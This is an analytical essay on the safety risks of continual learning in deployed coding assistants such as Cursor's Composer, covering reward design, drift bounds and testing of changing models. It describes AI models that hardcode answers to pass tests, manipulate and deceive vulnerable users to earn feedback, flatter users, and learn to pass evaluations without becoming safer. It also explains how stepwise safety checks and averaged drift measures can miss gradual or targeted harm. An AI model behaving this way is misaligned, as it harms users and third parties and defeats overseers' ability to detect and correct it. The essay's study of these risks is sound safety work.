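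The reward may not capture what users want. Even in the case of the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its own monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the problem. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it, dislike it and respond in time to affect the reward. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In the toy coding task, a user who sees the tests pass might keep the hardcoded answers and discover the problem weeks later, after the edit has counted as a success.

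A model can also earn good feedback by manipulating the person who gives it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with RL on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

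A group that small can noticeably affect a measure like Cursor's. If a model manipulated 2 per cent of its users into no longer sending dissatisfied messages, and they had previously sent them as often as everyone else, the overall rate would fall by 2 per cent. That is nearly two-thirds of the improvement reported for Composer 1.5. Nothing suggests that Composer did this, and it is hard to manipulate programmers into accepting code that won't run. But no one could tell from this measure alone whether a model had manipulated its users or done better work.

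The users in that study were simulated, but the flattering GPT-4o update showed a milder version of the problem with real ones.

Users may also like behaviour that harms somebody else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The student has little reason to object. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model could similarly learn to refuse less. Most people who push back when a coding assistant refuses a request have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from user satisfaction becomes more willing to comply. Malicious users are also satisfied when they get help, so the model never learns from this feedback to treat the two groups differently.

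Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that quickly break the user's own code. It is much weaker for flattery, damage that appears later, and harm to third parties.

### Why learning in use might approach the limit

In ordinary RL, the developer pays to generate rollouts. After deployment, users' requests produce them anyway, and customers pay for much of the computation. A developer who stops training when the next unit of computation would be worth more elsewhere therefore has a reason to continue for longer. Training after deployment also has no release date by which it must end.

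Deployment can also supply more attempts than a training run. If each cycle used 5 billion tokens and the average session had 100,000, a year of five-hour cycles would provide nearly 90 million rollouts. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would appear almost 90 times, compared with about five times in a training run of 5 million rollouts. An exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance would still probably not appear.

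Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose each update raises the odds of some behaviour by 1 per cent, too little to look alarming on its own. After about 1,750 updates, the odds have grown 37-million-fold, and a behaviour that began at one in a million now occurs 97 per cent of the time.

After deployment, the reward also comes from tasks the developer didn't choose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes deployment as a new stage of post-training whose objective is to do well at whatever job the system has. Some jobs reward bad habits. People paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople can become better at manipulation. Developers can remove environments that reward such habits from an ordinary training run, but they have less control over what customers ask a deployed system to do.

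Variety may matter more than the number of updates, as it did in the calculations in *Physics of RL*. A widely used agent is given a huge range of tasks, and many different people judge the results. Reasoning about reward may transfer between these tasks better than local skills do. If so, learning in deployment could favour reward-seeking even if the system stays far from the maximum reward on every task.

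### Why it might never get there

The best policy changes when users take on new projects or software libraries change, so a deployed system may be chasing a target that keeps moving. In a simple model, the target moves a distance $v$ before each update, and the update then closes a fraction $k$ of the remaining gap. Over time, the gap settles at

$$\frac{v(1-k)}{k}$$

If each update closes 10 per cent of the gap, the system stays nine steps of target movement behind, however long it runs.

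Developers also change the optimization target when they repair the reward. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions would have become more common if Cursor had kept the original rules. But repeated repairs could make each exploit short-lived and still favour reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker can adapt to new rules at once.

Live use also gives developers a reason to limit exploration. Dzhulgakov points out that a failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, while a strange answer gives a real user a bad experience. The theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter about agents that try everything is more relevant here than in a sandbox, because a company can't undo everything an agent does in the world. If developers keep deployed systems from trying dangerous strategies, the exploration gap can remain even after millions of sessions.

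The tests before each deployment can block some harmful updates, much as checkpoint selection does before an ordinary release. But they catch only the problems they measure, and they may not stay independent of the training data. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on CursorBench because its training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor also uses CursorBench to help decide whether a Composer update can ship.

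Replacing the base model interrupts the accumulation more thoroughly. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes training that began with the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* reports that Grok 4.5 began with a new pretrained model. Two months allow about 290 updates at five-hour intervals. If each update raises the odds of a behaviour by 1 per cent, together they multiply the odds by about 18. The one-in-a-million behaviour would reach only about 18 in a million before the developers started again, instead of becoming the norm after a year.

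A new base model doesn't necessarily erase everything earlier models learned, though. Grok 4.5's training data includes interactions between developers and earlier agents, so it may have learned some of those agents' habits by imitation. Old models can also stay in service. Cursor kept Composer 2.5 available after launching Grok 4.5, so updates to the older model could in principle continue.

These points make steady convergence on one fixed optimum unlikely. They are weaker reasons to expect that a model won't develop a general habit of reasoning about reward, especially if developers change the rules often and keep the same weights in use for years. Cursor's published results are too limited to show which of these effects is stronger.

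### Bounded and unbounded updates

Updates are *unbounded* if they can take a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that developers tested before release, and *bounded* if they keep it within some limit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats the distinction as a matter of degree, and describes unbounded changes as especially risky when people can't read what the system has learned.

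Limiting how much each update can change a model doesn't limit the total change. Suppose developers block any candidate that scores more than 1 point below its predecessor on a safety test. Fifty candidates in a row could each lose 0.1 points and pass, leaving the model 5 points worse in less than eleven days. Comparing each candidate with the original release would reveal the decline. The same problem arises in training with a KL penalty when developers keep resetting the reference policy.

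The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests *drift bounds*, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version and be tested again if it moved too far. If that distance is averaged over all users, it can hide a change that affects only a few of them. Suppose that at release a model manipulates vulnerable users in one conversation in a thousand, and later does so in every conversation. For those users, the KL divergence is at least 6.9 nats. If they make up 2 per cent of all users and nothing else has changed, the average is only 0.14 nats.

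Cursor tests every checkpoint before deployment, but Jackson and colleagues describe no limit on how much a series of updates can change Composer. The total change is therefore limited mainly by what the tests catch and how long Cursor keeps the model.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release systems with unbounded, unreadable updates. They might keep such systems for internal use and regularly release tested snapshots. Users would then get a model with a definite stopping point, while the internal system kept learning.

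Competition could weaken that restraint. Developers of open models may release unbounded learners anyway, and if these are much more capable, other companies will be under pressure to follow. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, argues that a language model inventing one new field after another would have to keep changing its weights, because it couldn't fit centuries of new ideas into its context window. But if easily read notes are enough for most jobs, companies will have less reason to take the risk.

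### Testing a system that keeps changing

A test before release covers one version of a system, which is enough if every user gets that version and it doesn't change. With continual learning, copies of one system can diverge as they meet different users, and each copy's answers influence what people ask it next. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patient privacy. Ordinary training already has side effects that few people would think to test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins.

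Testing after every update would be ideal but quickly becomes impractical. Cursor can run automated tests on each checkpoint because it has a single sequence of them. But if a thorough safety evaluation took two weeks, Cursor could deploy 67 newer checkpoints before it ended. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would multiply the number of models to test. Systems that learn separately from each user would increase that number much further.

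Another difficulty in testing memory is that evaluators can't easily imitate months of events in which each led to the next, even though they can fill a system's memory with invented records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a live system tested more often could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Stephanie Chan argued in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that alignment methods face the same difficulty. Many of them assume a single base model that stays the same. Developers normally do safety training before release, and later learning could undo it by changing the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL on a model's own answers causes less forgetting, which suggests that this danger may be smaller in Cursor's cycle than when developers retrain a model on other people's data.

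Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing *trajectories*, the paths along which a system's behaviour changes. Evaluators would put copies of the system through long sequences of simulated use and periodically pause their learning to test them. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

Such predictions work only if similar histories lead to similar behaviour. If each update shrinks the difference between two copies by 10 per cent, about half a per cent of it remains after 50 updates. If the difference instead grows by 10 per cent with each update, it becomes 117 times as large, and a small error in measuring the system's current state can ruin the forecast. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so even if every simulated copy settles into a harmless one, a rare sequence of experiences could lead a deployed copy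 into a different one.

Developers could choose update rules that shrink differences between copies. They could also stop a system from learning beyond the point where predictions are reliable, or use monitors that pause learning and undo recent changes. Either of the last two measures would restore a stopping point until evaluators tested the system again. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that such measures are voluntary, and that market and reputational pressure may persuade only some developers to adopt them.
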